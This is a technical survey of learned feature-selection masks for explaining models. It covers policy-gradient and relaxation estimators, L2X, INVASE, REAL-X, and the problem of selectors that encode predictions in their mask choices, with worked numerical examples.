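Sampling random masks is a poor way to score the patches of a single image. For the additive reward, flipping each patch once takes 197 runs of the predictor and gives every marginal contribution exactly, while 195 random masks leave an error as large as the contribution being estimated. Policy gradient still works with such noisy estimates because no single step needs to be accurate. With a small step size, the noise averages out over many steps. If one network sets the keep probabilities for many inputs, the noise also averages out across inputs.

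The noise is also a problem in practice. Correia and Lecue (2019), in *Human-in-the-Loop Feature Selection*, trained a network to output separate inclusion probabilities for each example, once with the score-function estimator and once with a continuous relaxation. The score-function version was noisier, and they first had to train it for 40 passes through the data without feature selection.

### The leave-one-out baseline

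The average reward is unknown and changes as the coins change. One remedy is to draw K masks at a time and give each mask the average reward of the other K − 1 as its baseline. Since the masks are independent, that average doesn't depend on the mask whose reward it adjusts, so the gradient estimate stays unbiased. The method needs no extra network to predict the reward, and the same masks supply both the gradient and the baseline. *Learning Hard Alignments with Variational Inference* (2017) called this the leave-one-out baseline. Later writers usually credit the method to a 2019 paper by Wouter Kool and colleagues, as does *Back to Basics* (2024), which used it to train language models from human feedback.

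The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives an equivalent form that is easier to program. Let R_k be the reward of mask k and R̄ the average of all K rewards. The estimate for feature i is

1/(K − 1) · Σ (m_i − λ_i)(R_k − R̄),

with the sum running over the K masks. Han and Hu show that this is exactly the usual unbiased estimate of a covariance from a sample. The differences R_k − R̄ add up to zero, so any constant in the other factor cancels, and one could even leave out λ_i. Dividing by K instead of K − 1 shrinks the estimate by the factor (K − 1)/K, which a slightly larger step size offsets.

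Estimating the average from so few masks adds variance. For the additive reward with 196 features, Han and Hu's variance formula implies about twice the variance that a known average would give when K = 2, and 11% more when K = 10. All this assumes that the masks come from the current coins. Methods that reuse older masks and clip the correction for doing so, as PPO does, can lose the guarantee that adding a constant to the reward changes nothing.

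### Where the coins settle

If the reward is f(m) alone and no feature lowers the output, keeping every feature maximizes the reward, which doesn't show which features matter. Methods that learn masks therefore also subtract a penalty for each feature kept. With a penalty of 0.3 per feature in the three-feature example, the reward is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 for keeping A and B, 0 for keeping only one of them, and 0.1 for keeping no features.

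The slope of the expected reward in λ_A is now 0.2 + 0.4 λ_B − 0.3, which is positive only if λ_B is above 0.25. If all three keep probabilities start at 0.5, those for A and B rise to 1 and the one for C falls to 0, which is the right answer. If they start at 0.2, all three fall to 0, leaving the empty mask. This happens because A and B are worth keeping only together, and masks that keep both are too rare at the start to raise either probability. Williams reports that REINFORCE tends to converge to local optima like this one. A variant that added a bonus for randomness to the reward did better on some tasks.

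Like the multilinear extension, the expected reward is linear in each inclusion probability λ_i with the others held fixed. Moving the probabilities one at a time to 0 or 1, whichever is better, never lowers the reward, so some setting with every λ_i at 0 or 1 always attains the maximum. The procedure therefore tends to produce a selection of features rather than graded scores. An inclusion probability of 0.7 partway through training may reflect only how long the training has run. Researchers who first applied the method to text wanted a selection anyway.

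### Selecting words that are enough for a prediction

In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) looked for rationales, which are short pieces of a text that are enough on their own to make a prediction. For a beer review that gives five stars for appearance, a good rationale is the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

They trained two networks together. A selector network, which they call the generator, reads the whole review and outputs a probability of keeping each word. The predictor then sees only the words that the sampled mask keeps and estimates the rating. No one tells the networks which words are right. The reward is the negative of a cost with three parts:

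- the squared error of the predicted rating;
- a charge for each word kept;
- a charge, twice as large, for each place where the mask switches between keeping and removing, which favours unbroken phrases.

Lei and colleagues trained the selector with the score-function rule and the predictor with ordinary gradients, using the same sampled masks for both. They used no baseline and mentioned variance reduction only as a possible improvement. The rationales were poor early in training but became accurate after a few passes through the data.

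One version of the selector decides independently whether to keep each word, with probabilities that depend on the whole review. The other version is recurrent, so each choice also depends on the choices before it. Independent choices cannot be coordinated across a phrase, so the first version can reduce the penalty for switching between kept and dropped words only by moving its probabilities closer to 0 or 1. If two neighbouring words each have a 0.5 probability of being kept, the selector keeps one and drops the other half the time. At 0.9, this happens 18% of the time.

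The data were about 1.58 million reviews from the website BeerAdvocate, 145 words long on average, with separate ratings for aspects such as appearance, smell and palate. A reviewer who likes one aspect of a beer tends to like the others, so a model could predict the rating for smell from remarks about taste. To limit this, Lei and colleagues trained on 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect in which the ratings differed more than usual. They tested on 994 reviews in which people had marked the aspect that each sentence describes. Precision is the share of selected words that fall in a sentence about the right aspect:

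| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on words and word pairs | 38.3% | 21.6% | 24.9% |
| Attention weights | 80.6% | 88.4% | 65.3% |
| Independent coins | 94.8% | 93.8% | 79.3% |
| Recurrent selector | 96.3% | 95.1% | 80.2% |

All the methods selected about the same number of words, 13% or 14% of the text for appearance and 7% for each of the other two aspects. The attention model computes a weighted average over the words, and its selection is the words with the largest weights.

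Both learned selectors clearly beat the alternatives, and selecting words independently lowers precision by at most 1.5 percentage points. But the test is lenient, because any word in the right sentence counts as correct, even "the", and precision doesn't penalise leaving out something important.

A second experiment was less favourable to independent coins. Lei and colleagues trained the networks to find similar questions on the help forum AskUbuntu, where the text is often long and full of irrelevant detail. They measured mean average precision, which is higher when the truly similar questions come nearer the top of the list. The full body of the question gave 53.0 and the title alone 60.0. With about a tenth of the words, independent coins reached 53.6 and the recurrent selector 54.6. The gap was wider in the runs that did best on the development data, where independent coins scored 52.6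 and the recurrent selector 55.6, but the recurrent selector also kept more of the text (33% against 20%).

The rationale explains a predictor trained on rationales from the start, not an existing model that normally reads the full text.

### Deleting the fewest words that change a decision

In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) searched for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the label given by a trained classifier, which they kept fixed. A review of 120 words has about 10^36 subsets, too many to test, so they trained a policy to choose which words to delete. For each word, the policy takes the classifier's internal representation and outputs a probability of deletion. The reward is 1 divided by the number of deleted words if the classifier gives the remaining words a different label, and 0 otherwise. A penalty discourages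 switching between deleting and keeping words within a sentence.

This reward jumps when the label changes and is flat elsewhere, so differentiating it directly would give no useful gradient, but the score-function rule works unmodified. The baseline is a second network's prediction of the reward from the review. This prediction depends on the review and not on the sampled deletions, so the gradient estimate stays unbiased.

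They used about 870,000 TripAdvisor hotel reviews, with ratings from 1 to 5 for value, rooms, service and location. For each aspect, they chose the 50,000 reviews in which that aspect's rating differed most from the others. They explained two classifiers: a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the text in both directions, and a memory network, which uses attention over words and sentences.

The results are a handful of reviews with the deleted words highlighted. Many of the highlighted phrases concern the right aspect. For the LSTM, the policy had to delete more words and sometimes deleted passages about other aspects. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky conclude that the memory network is the better and more interpretable model. That is possible, but the policy for the LSTM may just have learned less well, and we can't tell which without the true smallest sets for comparison. The LSTM was also a weak classifier,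 with 30% to 51% accuracy on a five-way choice, so some of its decisions may have been easy to overturn.

A smallest set also leaves out some relevant features by design. Suppose the three-feature predictor answers "yes" when its output is above 0.5. Deleting either A or B alone changes the answer and gives a reward of 1, while deleting both gives only 1/2. A policy that maximises the reward will therefore usually delete one of the two and almost never the other, although A and B have exactly the same effect on the output.

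## Selector networks and the choice of gradient estimator (2018–2020)

*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced L2X, which explains an existing model by training a selector network to pick k features for each input. Because the user fixes k in advance, the selector is not trained to find the smallest set of features that works.

### L2X and the k most informative features

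Let X be the input and Y a label drawn with the class probabilities that the model gives for X. Let X_S be the part of the input that the selector keeps. L2X looks for the selector with the highest mutual information I(X_S; Y), which measures how much knowing X_S reduces the uncertainty about Y. It can be written as

I(X_S; Y) = E[log P(Y | X_S)] + constant,

where the constant doesn't depend on the selector. The difficulty is that P(Y | X_S), the chance of a label given only the kept features, is unknown, because the model accepts only complete inputs. Chen and colleagues therefore train a predictor network q, which receives the input with the removed features set to zero. For any q, the average of log q(Y | X_S) is at most the average of log P(Y | X_S), and the two are equal only when q matches P. Training the selector and q together to maximise

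E[log q(Y | X_S)]

therefore raises a lower bound on the mutual information.

Suppose f(m) in the three-feature example is the probability of the answer "yes" given the features that m keeps. The full input gives "yes" with probability 0.9, so a mask's score is 0.9 log f(m) + 0.1 log(1 − f(m)). The score is −0.33 for masks that keep both A and B, −1.12 for masks that keep one of them and −2.08 for masks that keep neither. With k = 2 the best mask keeps A and B. With k = 1 the selector can keep only one of A and B, which are equally good, and with k = 3 it has to include the null feature C.

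To draw a feature at random, L2X adds independent Gumbel noise to each feature's log probability. Taking the feature with the largest total would give an exact sample, but taking a maximum has no useful derivative, so L2X divides the totals by a temperature τ and applies the softmax function to get positive weights that sum to 1. These weights follow the Concrete distribution, also called Gumbel-softmax. With two features whose totals differ by 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27 at τ = 1, and 0.99995 and 0.00005 at τ = 0.1, the temperature Chen and colleagues used. L2X makes k such draws and gives each feature its largest weight across them.

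Two draws can pick the same feature. If the selector gives A and B probability 1/2 each, this happens half the time, so half the training masks keep only one of the pair. The final explanation avoids this by ranking the features by the selector's output and taking the top k.

Chen and colleagues used L2X to explain a film-review classifier with 90% accuracy, picking ten words from each review. The reviews averaged 231 words. Given only the ten words, the classifier assigned the same label as it did to the full review 90.8% of the time. People who saw only those words agreed with the classifier on 84.4% of reviews, slightly more than people who read the full text (83.3%). A second classifier, which tells handwritten 3s from 8s, kept the same label for 95.8% of images when given only four of the 49 patches.

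Chen and colleagues also used four synthetic data sets with ten features, where they knew which features determined the label. They reported the median rank of the true features instead of the share that L2X found. L2X did best on two sets, tied with two other methods on a third, and was close to optimal on the fourth, as were all the other methods. But they set k to the number of true features, which a user wouldn't know.

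### INVASE and a penalty for each feature

The number of relevant features can also vary between inputs. Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar (2019), in *INVASE*, replaced the fixed k with a penalty on the size of the mask. For an input x, the objective is to minimise

KL( p(Y | x) ‖ p(Y | x_m) ) + c · |m|,

where x_m is the masked input, |m| is the number of features kept and c is the penalty per feature. The KL divergence is the average, over labels drawn from p(Y | x), of log p(Y | x) − log p(Y | x_m). Only the second term depends on the mask, so minimising the divergence is the same as maximising L2X's score.

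In the three-feature example the divergence is 0 with both A and B, 0.79 with one of them and 1.76 with neither. Keeping both is best if c is below 0.79, keeping one if c is between 0.79 and 0.96, and keeping nothing if c is above 0.96.

INVASE trains three networks:

- The selector network reads the input and outputs an inclusion probability λ_i for each feature. Independent coin flips with these probabilities then give the mask.
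- The predictor network q predicts the label from the masked input.
- The baseline network b predicts the label from the full input.

The predictor and baseline networks learn by ordinary gradients from the true labels in the data. As Covert and colleagues point out, INVASE therefore explains its own predictor network and not a separate existing model. The selector can't learn this way, because no derivative passes through a coin flip, so it uses the score-function rule. With λ_i as the sigmoid of θ_i, the gradient for feature i is

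E[(m_i − λ_i)(log q(y | x_m) − log b(y | x))] − c λ_i (1 − λ_i).

The last term needs no sampling, because the expected size of the mask is the sum of the inclusion probabilities. Backpropagation then carries the gradient from θ_i to the selector's weights.

The baseline network's log-probability doesn't depend on the mask, so subtracting it doesn't bias the gradient estimate, and it adjusts for some inputs being harder to classify than others. However, according to *Explainability as statistical inference* (Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues, 2023), Yoon and colleagues acknowledged during peer review that the baseline did not improve their results. The three-feature example suggests why. With fair coins and the label "yes", subtracting the full input's log-probability reduces the variance of A's estimate by only 14%, while subtracting the average over masks reduces it by 83%. The full input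 is usually easier to classify than a masked one, so its log-probability is a poor estimate of the average reward.

### How well INVASE finds the relevant features

Yoon and colleagues tested INVASE on six synthetic data sets with 11 independent, normally distributed features. In Syn1, the probability of one label is 1/(1 + exp(X1·X2)), so neither X1 nor X2 is informative without the other. The label depends on the squares of X3 to X6 in Syn2, and on a sum of different functions of X7 to X10 in Syn3. In the other three sets, the sign of X11 decides which of two earlier rules applies. Syn4 combines the rules from Syn1 and Syn2, Syn5 those from Syn1 and Syn3, and Syn6 those from Syn2 and Syn3.

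INVASE found every relevant feature and no others in Syn1 to Syn3. Sun and Wang (2022), in *Toward Causal-Aware RL*, reran it on the harder datasets, then again with 89 irrelevant features added. Each cell below gives the percentage of relevant features that the method found, then the percentage of its selected features that were irrelevant.

| Data set | Features | INVASE, original results | INVASE, Sun and Wang's rerun | INVASE with a curriculum |
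|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn4 | 11 | 99.8 / 10.3 | 98.6 / 1.6 | 99.7 / 3.4 |
| Syn5 | 11 | 84.8 / 1.1 | 82.1 / 1.0 | 99.3 / 1.6 |
| Syn6 | 11 | 90.1 / 7.4 | 92.3 / 1.7 | 99.6 / 2.9 |
| Syn4 | 100 | 66.3 / 40.5 | 27.0 / 6.5 | 100.0 / 43.0 |
| Syn5 | 100 | 73.2 / 23.7 | 56.4 / 37.9 | 91.9 / 8.1 |
| Syn6 | 100 | 90.5 / 15.4 | 90.1 / 43.7 | 98.9 / 7.0 |

With 11 features INVASE does well, though it misses some relevant features in Syn5 and Syn6. With 100 it is much less reliable, and the original results and the rerun differ widely. (A criticism from 2021 applies even to good results: a selector trained together with its predictor can signal the label through its choice of mask.)

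### The collapse to empty masks

Sun and Wang report that a large penalty always led INVASE to select nothing. Selecting nothing is sometimes the correct answer to the problem as posed, as in the three-feature example when c is above 0.96. But INVASE also selected nothing when some features were worth selecting despite the penalty, which they attribute to insufficient exploration.

Joint training probably makes this problem worse. In Syn1, keeping both X1 and X2 has no benefit until the predictor network has learned how they combine, but the penalty lowers the probability of keeping each feature from the first step. As masks that keep both become rarer, the predictor network has fewer examples from which to learn the combination.

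Sun and Wang's remedy is a curriculum, which starts with an easier problem and gradually makes it harder. It has two parts. The penalty c starts at zero and rises to its final value, such as 0.2 or 0.3. The penalty term also changes from c · |m| to

c · | |m| − pN |,

where N is the number of features and the target share p falls from 0.5 to 0. At first the selector therefore pays for keeping either more or less than half the features, which rules out the empty mask while the predictor network is learning.

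In every row of the table, the curriculum found a larger share of the relevant features than Sun and Wang's rerun of plain INVASE. On Syn4 with 100 features it found all of them, but the selector had probably learned which features matter across the whole data set without learning to switch between them. A selector that always kept the same seven features, X1 to X6 and X11, would also find every relevant feature. Four of the seven would be irrelevant when Syn1's rule applies and two when Syn2's does, which averages to the 43% in the table. The rerun of INVASE on Syn6 fits the same pattern. Always keeping X11 and seven of the eight features X3 to X10 would find 90% of the relevant features, and 44% of the features kept would be irrelevant.

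Even without a collapse, the penalty is hard to set. Senetaire and colleagues found that the same penalty gave masks of very different sizes depending on how they filled in the removed pixels. In their main experiments they fixed the share of selected features instead, because a user can often guess a sensible share but not a sensible value of c.

### What a continuous relaxation changes

L2X and INVASE also differ in how they estimate gradients, and this choice is separate from the objective. An independent coin has its own version of the Concrete distribution. Draw u uniformly between 0 and 1, let L = log u − log(1 − u), and set

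s_i = sigmoid((θ_i + L) / τ).

Rounding s_i to the nearer of 0 and 1 gives a coin flip with exactly the probability λ_i. Without rounding, s_i varies smoothly with θ_i, so the chain rule gives

∂R(s)/∂θ_i = (∂R/∂s_i) · s_i (1 − s_i) / τ.

This is the reparameterisation trick. All the randomness is in u, which doesn't depend on θ_i, so averaging the derivative over draws of u gives the gradient of the expected relaxed reward, E[R(s)]. E[R(s)] is a different quantity from E[R(m)], the expected reward of a mask of zeros and ones.

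Take feature A of the example with B always present and a fair coin for A. The output is 0.3 without A and 0.9 with it, so the true gradient is 0.15. If the output rises in a straight line as s_A goes from 0 to 1, the estimators compare as follows:

| Estimator | Average estimate | Standard deviation of one draw |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxation, τ = 1 | 0.100 | 0.04 |
| Relaxation, τ = 0.5 | 0.129 | 0.11 |
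| Relaxation, τ = 0.1 | 0.149 | 0.36 |
| Policy gradient, no baseline | 0.150 | 0.30 |
| Policy gradient, baseline 0.6 | 0.150 | 0 |

Lowering the temperature removes the bias but adds noise. At τ = 0.1, most draws of s_A are so close to 0 or 1 that the derivative is nearly zero, and a few draws near the middle contribute nearly all of the gradient. The relaxation is then noisier than plain policy gradient, and policy gradient with a good baseline beats every relaxation in the table.

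The relaxation has an advantage when there are many features. The derivative ∂R/∂s_i isolates the effect of feature i, whereas a policy gradient also picks up the random effects of the other features. In the additive example with 196 patches, policy gradient needed 195 masks to reduce the typical error to the size of the gradient. At τ = 0.1 the relaxation needs six, regardless of the number of patches. Interactions between features would add some noise, but this difference explains why many researchers preferred relaxations. *Learning to Maximize Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2023), for example, chose the Concrete distribution because variance can make REINFORCE ineffective.

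Unlike policy gradient, however, the relaxation needs the predictor's derivatives at partly masked inputs. A decision tree's output is flat between its thresholds, so its derivatives there are zero and no number of samples will reveal the 0.15. L2X can explain a black box because it differentiates its own predictor network q instead of the original model, but q may use the features differently from the model it imitates. A neural network's response to a scaled-down feature can also be largely unrelated to its response to a missing one. A feature multiplied by 0.1 still carries its value, and a network trained on such inputs can learn to amplify it.

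### Stochastic gates

Yamada, Lindenbaum and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Selection using Stochastic Gates*, proposed a relaxation with normally distributed noise. The gate for feature i is

z_i = max(0, min(1, μ_i + ε_i)),

where ε_i has mean zero and a fixed standard deviation, and training adjusts μ_i. The expected number of open gates is the sum of Φ(μ_i / sd), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and sd is the standard deviation of the noise. This sum is differentiable and serves as the penalty. Unlike L2X and INVASE, the method learns one set of gates for the whole data set, so it shows which features a model needs in general and does not explain single predictions.

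An early version, *Feature Selection using Stochastic Gates* (2018), sets the standard deviation to 0.5 and starts every μ_i at 0.5. At first, about 16% of the gates are exactly 0, another 16% are exactly 1, and the other 68% are in between. Only gates in between pass a gradient from the prediction error to μ_i. A later draw of the noise can reopen a closed gate. In a version without noise, a feature that reached zero early in training stayed there.

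Yamada and colleagues compared their stochastic gates with the hard-concrete distribution, which stretches s_i beyond the range 0 to 1 and then clips it, producing exact zeros and ones. Its noise follows the logistic distribution, which produces extreme values more often than the normal distribution. With each kind of gate, they trained a network 20 times to tell 3s from 8s, tuning both kinds to keep six pixels. The variance in the number of pixels kept was 1 for the stochastic gates and 3.8 for hard-concrete, with similar accuracy (92.4% and 91.7%). The stochastic gates also chose pixels more consistently.

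These figures measure variation between training runs, which also depends on the starting weights, so they are only indirect evidence about gradient noise. But for someone who wants a list of relevant genes, the stability of the list matters more than the gradient noise. On breast cancer data with 221 variables, the stochastic gates kept two variables in all five runs, while hard-concrete kept 14 on average and predicted survival slightly less well.

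The method is still in use. *Contextual Feature Selection with Conditional Stochastic Gates* (2023) lets each μ_i depend on context, and *GRAFT* (2026) uses the original gates for survival analysis.

### REBAR and antithetic pairs

*REBAR* (2017) combines the two approaches. It starts from the score-function estimate and subtracts a second estimate computed from a relaxed mask. The two tend to err in the same direction, so much of the noise cancels. Since the relaxed reward depends on the sampled mask, subtracting it alone would bias the result, so REBAR adds back its expected contribution, which the reparameterisation trick can estimate with little noise. For independent coins the estimate is

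(m_i − λ_i)(R(m) − η R(s′)) + η [∂R(s)/∂θ_i − ∂R(s′)/∂θ_i],

where s is a fresh relaxed mask, s′ is a relaxed mask drawn so that rounding it gives m, and η sets the strength of the correction. With η = 0 this is plain policy gradient. For any fixed η and temperature the average is the true gradient, so the temperature affects only the noise. But REBAR needs three runs of the predictor per estimate and, like the relaxation, needs its derivatives.

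Antithetic estimators reduce the noise using outputs alone. They draw masks in pairs that differ as much as the inclusion probabilities allow. DisARM, which Zhe Dong, Andriy Mnih and George Tucker introduced in 2020, draws a uniform number u_i for each feature. One mask keeps the feature if u_i is below λ_i, and the other keeps it if 1 − u_i is below λ_i. Where the masks agree on a feature, its estimate is zero. Where they disagree, the estimate is

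½ · max(λ_i, 1 − λ_i) · (reward of the mask with feature i − reward of the mask without it).

With fair coins, the two masks are always complements, as in halved Owen sampling. In the three-feature example, the estimate for A, a quarter of the difference, is 0.2 when one mask keeps both A and B, and 0 when each mask keeps one of them. The estimate averages to the correct 0.1 and has a variance of 0.010, compared with 0.0225 for two independent masks with the leave-one-out baseline.

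This advantage almost disappears with 196 additive patches, where a complementary pair is only about half a percent less noisy than an independent one. Pairing removes the noise from the overall level of the reward, as the leave-one-out baseline does, but not the noise from the other patches. Also, at λ_i = 0.8, both masks keep the feature 60% of the time, and those pairs give no information about it.

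The choice of estimator may matter less than these variances suggest. Senetaire and colleagues compared REINFORCE, Gumbel-softmax and REBAR on images that place a handwritten digit beside an item of clothing. The label is the digit, so any pixel selected from the clothing is an error. With independent Bernoulli masks, all three estimators gave similar accuracy and similar selections. The estimator did affect how many pixels the selector kept at a given penalty, so if estimators are compared at a single penalty, a difference in mask size could look like a difference in quality. The test covers only one kind of image, and long training may have averaged out much of the gradient noise.

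### Relaxed masks inside language models

Relaxed masks now do very well when researchers can differentiate the whole model. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, September 2026) used a relaxed mask to score the internal parts of language models, such as attention heads and the connections between components. The method replaces a part's value with its value on a contrasting input, instead of removing part of the text.

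It learns one score S_i per part. Each training step draws a random budget k between 1 and one less than the number of parts, and sets the mask to

α_i = sigmoid(S_i + c_k),

where the method chooses the shift c_k so that the mask values add up to k. A part with α_i = 0.3 takes 30% of its own value and 70% of the contrasting one. Backpropagation then adjusts the scores. The only randomness in the mask comes from k, and there is no size penalty to tune, so the collapse to an empty mask can't occur. Because the same scores must work for every budget, they rank all the parts at once.

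All scores start at zero, so at first every part has the same mask value, and the random budget moves this value along the diagonal in Owen's integral. Arora and colleagues prove that the first training step gives, on average, a centred version of Integrated Gradients, which averages derivatives along a straight line between two inputs. Later steps move away from Integrated Gradients as the scores become unequal.

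The method averaged 5.6 on the secret test set of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers 12 task-model combinations. The runner-up averaged 1.95. The benchmark keeps only the highest-ranked parts of the model and measures how strongly it still prefers the right answer to the wrong one, relative to the intact model. A score near 1 would mean matching the intact model at every mask size. At 5.6, the masked models prefer the right answer far more strongly than the intact ones do, so the ranking partly reflects which parts work against that answer. The method also trains directly on this preference, which gives it an advantage over methods that only measure derivatives.

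Arora and colleagues noticed that the measure has no upper limit and added another, which counts how often the correct answer remains the top prediction and gives more weight to small masks. On this measure, their method scored either highest or just behind Integrated Gradients, depending on the type of part. It also beat two older methods of learning masks, one based on hard-concrete gates, even though these required about 50 times as much computation because they need separate training for each mask size.

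The mask can stay relaxed even when the reward has no derivative. Arora and colleagues scored changes in a model's weights by their effect on the text it generates. They sampled replies, had another model grade them, and used policy gradient to raise the probability of the better ones. They backpropagated the derivatives of those probabilities through the mask to the scores for the weight changes, which requires access to the model's weights.

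## When the choice of mask reveals the prediction (2021)

A mask carries information beyond the values of the features it keeps. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained L2X to keep a single pixel of each image in MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. L2X's predictor network still classified 96.0% of the test images correctly, which it couldn't have done from the value of one pixel alone. The selector, which sees the whole image, had classified the digit and signalled the answer through its choice of pixel. The predictor could learn this code because the two networks train together towards the same objective. Jethani and colleagues call this encoding.

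*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) had already described this problem in networks that select words, calling it degeneration. In *Adversarial Infidelity Learning for Model Interpretation* (2020), Liang, Bai and colleagues gave the example of a selector that hides the first half of the features for positive cases and the second half for negative ones. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) gives an example for text, where a selector could keep a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one.

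### Why one kept feature can be enough

In the three-feature example, suppose a selector keeps only the null feature C on this kind of input and on no other kind. A predictor network trained alongside it can learn to output 0.9, the same as for the full input, whenever the mask keeps only C. The KL divergence in INVASE's objective is then 0, as it is when the mask keeps A and B, but the penalty is c instead of 2c. For any penalty above zero, keeping the useless feature therefore scores better on the joint objective than keeping the two useful ones.

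Jethani and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose the input determines the label with certainty, there are at least as many features as classes, and the penalty grows with each feature kept. Then the best joint solution keeps at most one feature per input. They prove this by counting masks. For example, an image of 784 pixels has 785 masks that keep at most one pixel, which is more than enough to give each of the ten digits its own mask. Perfect prediction is therefore possible with at most one pixel, and any solution that keeps more incurs a higher penalty without improving accuracy.

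The selector can encode the prediction in its choice of mask even when labels are uncertain, by assigning a different mask to each set of class probabilities. There are 307,721 masks that keep at most two pixels, which is enough to convey the probabilities in fine detail without using any pixel's value.

### Features that decide which rule applies

Encoding can also be partial, which is harder to notice because the features the selector keeps do affect the label. In the synthetic data set Syn4, the label depends on X1 and X2 when X11 is negative, and on X3 to X6 otherwise. X11 is a branching feature, which Jethani and colleagues call a control flow feature, because it affects the label only through which rule applies.

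A jointly trained selector can leave out X11, the feature that determines which of the two rules applies. The predictor network can infer that the first rule applies when the selector keeps X1 and X2, and that the second applies when it keeps X3 to X6. Keeping X11 as well would add to the penalty without improving the prediction. Jethani and colleagues prove that whenever each rule uses a different set of features, the best joint solution omits every feature that only chooses between rules.

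They give the example of patients with chest pain, for whom a blood test for troponin shows whether the heart is injured. If the result is abnormal, heart imaging is the best guide to the risk of death. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. An explanation that shows only the relevant image hides why that image was relevant.

When INVASE misses a relevant feature in these data sets, it is almost always X11, the branching feature. In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) ran INVASE 20 times on each data set. It found 90%, 83% and 90% of the relevant features in Syn4, Syn5 and Syn6. When they added X11 to every selection that lacked it, all three figures rose to at least 99.8%.

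### Training the predictor on random masks

To fix this, Jethani and colleagues train the predictor on masks that the selector did not choose. For each training example, they flip a fair coin for every feature to decide whether to keep it. The mask is then independent of the input and the label, so there is no code to learn. The predictor's objective is the same as in L2X, but with random masks the optimal predictor outputs the true probability of each label given only the kept values. In the three-feature example, this predictor outputs 0.1 when only C is kept, and the divergence is 1.76, the same as for an empty mask.

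One use of this predictor is EVAL-X, an independent evaluator that predicts the labels from any selector's masks. If its accuracy is far below that of the selector's own predictor, the selector is probably encoding the prediction in its choice of mask. An older test is to train a new predictor on the selector's masks, but that predictor can learn the code too.

The explanation method REAL-X trains a selector to choose masks that work well for a predictor of this kind. The selector works like INVASE's, except that REBAR estimates its gradients. Training the predictor before the selector or alongside it gave similar results, since the selector's masks never affect the predictor's training.

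REAL-X differs from INVASE in both its gradient estimator and its predictor, so either could explain a better result. Jethani and colleagues therefore built a control, BASE-X, which has the same estimator, penalty and network sizes as REAL-X but trains its predictor on the selector's masks.

| Method | Digits: accuracy with own predictor | Digits: accuracy with EVAL-X | Branching feature kept (Syn4 / Syn5 / Syn6) | Radiologists' average rank |
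|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% | 24.3% / 31.2% / 61.5% | 3.57 |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% | 41.1% / 47.2% / 37.6% | 2.85 |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% | 35.0% / 24.5% / 27.2% | 2.29 |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% | 100% / 100% / 100% | 1.08 |

For the digits, each method used the setting that kept the fewest pixels while staying within 5% of the accuracy of a model given the whole image (97.8%). EVAL-X's accuracy from L2X's single pixel is barely better than random guessing among ten digits. BASE-X signalled some 1s and 7s with few or no pixels. INVASE kept mostly the same pixels for every digit, which looks more like poor optimisation than encoding.

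BASE-X fails in the same way as the older methods, so the gradient estimator can't explain REAL-X's advantage. That leaves joint training as the cause. However, Jethani and colleagues tuned the penalty separately for each method, and BASE-X ended up with penalties two to three times as high as REAL-X's, which also make it less likely to keep X11. The higher penalties may themselves result from joint training. BASE-X loses no accuracy by hiding X11, so tuning for accuracy doesn't reveal that the penalty is too high.

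EVAL-X is not a neutral test of REAL-X, because REAL-X's selector is trained against a predictor that is trained the same way as EVAL-X. Jethani and colleagues also scored the selections on the synthetic data with a method that depends less on this shared procedure, training a separate model on each of the 2,048 subsets of the 11 features. REAL-X again came first on all three data sets, although L2X and INVASE swapped places on Syn4.

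The other check used chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. For 50 of them, two radiologists saw each method's selection in random order and ranked the selections by whether they gave enough information for a diagnosis. They nearly always ranked REAL-X first. This check measures agreement with what doctors look for, which may differ from what the predictor uses, but masks that merely encoded the prediction in an arbitrary pattern would not pass it.

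REAL-X's accuracy still falls by seven points under EVAL-X on the digits. REAL-X's own predictor can't have learned a code from the selector's masks, because it never trains on them. More likely, the selector finds some masks on which that particular predictor happens to favour the right digit but another predictor doesn't.

### Random replacement values

REAL-X's predictor has to work with every possible subset of features, which is difficult when there are many features. Hide&Seek, a method by Ellinson and colleagues, avoids this by keeping joint training and changing the filler. It replaces each removed feature separately by marginal sampling. A removed feature then looks like an ordinary one, which makes it hard for the predictor to detect what the mask removed. The mask is relaxed, so each feature becomes a blend of its own value and a random one.

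They also explain how a fixed filler helps a selector hide X11. If the filler is zero, the selector can show X11 when it is negative and remove it when it is positive, and the predictor learns to treat zero as a sign that X11 is positive. Since X11 is positive half the time, the selector removes it in half of all cases. Over 20 runs, INVASE kept X11 about 51% of the time and L2X about 58%, while the median for both REAL-X and Hide&Seek was 100%.

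Hide&Seek took 5 seconds to train and explain the synthetic data, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X and 79 minutes for INVASE. It also scored higher than REAL-X when the features were real credit-card records, in which neighbouring months are highly correlated. The score, out of 100, combines finding the relevant features with avoiding irrelevant ones. Hide&Seek scored 74, 81 and 71 under the rules of Syn4, Syn5 and Syn6, and REAL-X scored 62, 66 and 52.

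When features are correlated, random replacements produce unnatural combinations that a predictor could in principle learn to detect. Ellinson and colleagues saw no sign of this in synthetic data, where Hide&Seek kept X11 more than 99.4% of the time even at a correlation of 0.9.

### Frozen predictors and unfamiliar inputs

Using a frozen predictor, whose weights stay fixed while the selector trains, also rules out a learned code. This is the natural choice for explaining an existing model, and FEX later used it. But most models train only on complete inputs, so masked inputs are out-of-distribution, or unlike anything in the training data, and training does not determine how the model responds to them.

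Suppose the fillers for A and B happen to raise a frozen predictor's output for mask 001 from 0.1 to 0.95. A selector whose reward is that output would then learn to keep only C. The explanation would be wrong even though the two networks had not adapted to each other.

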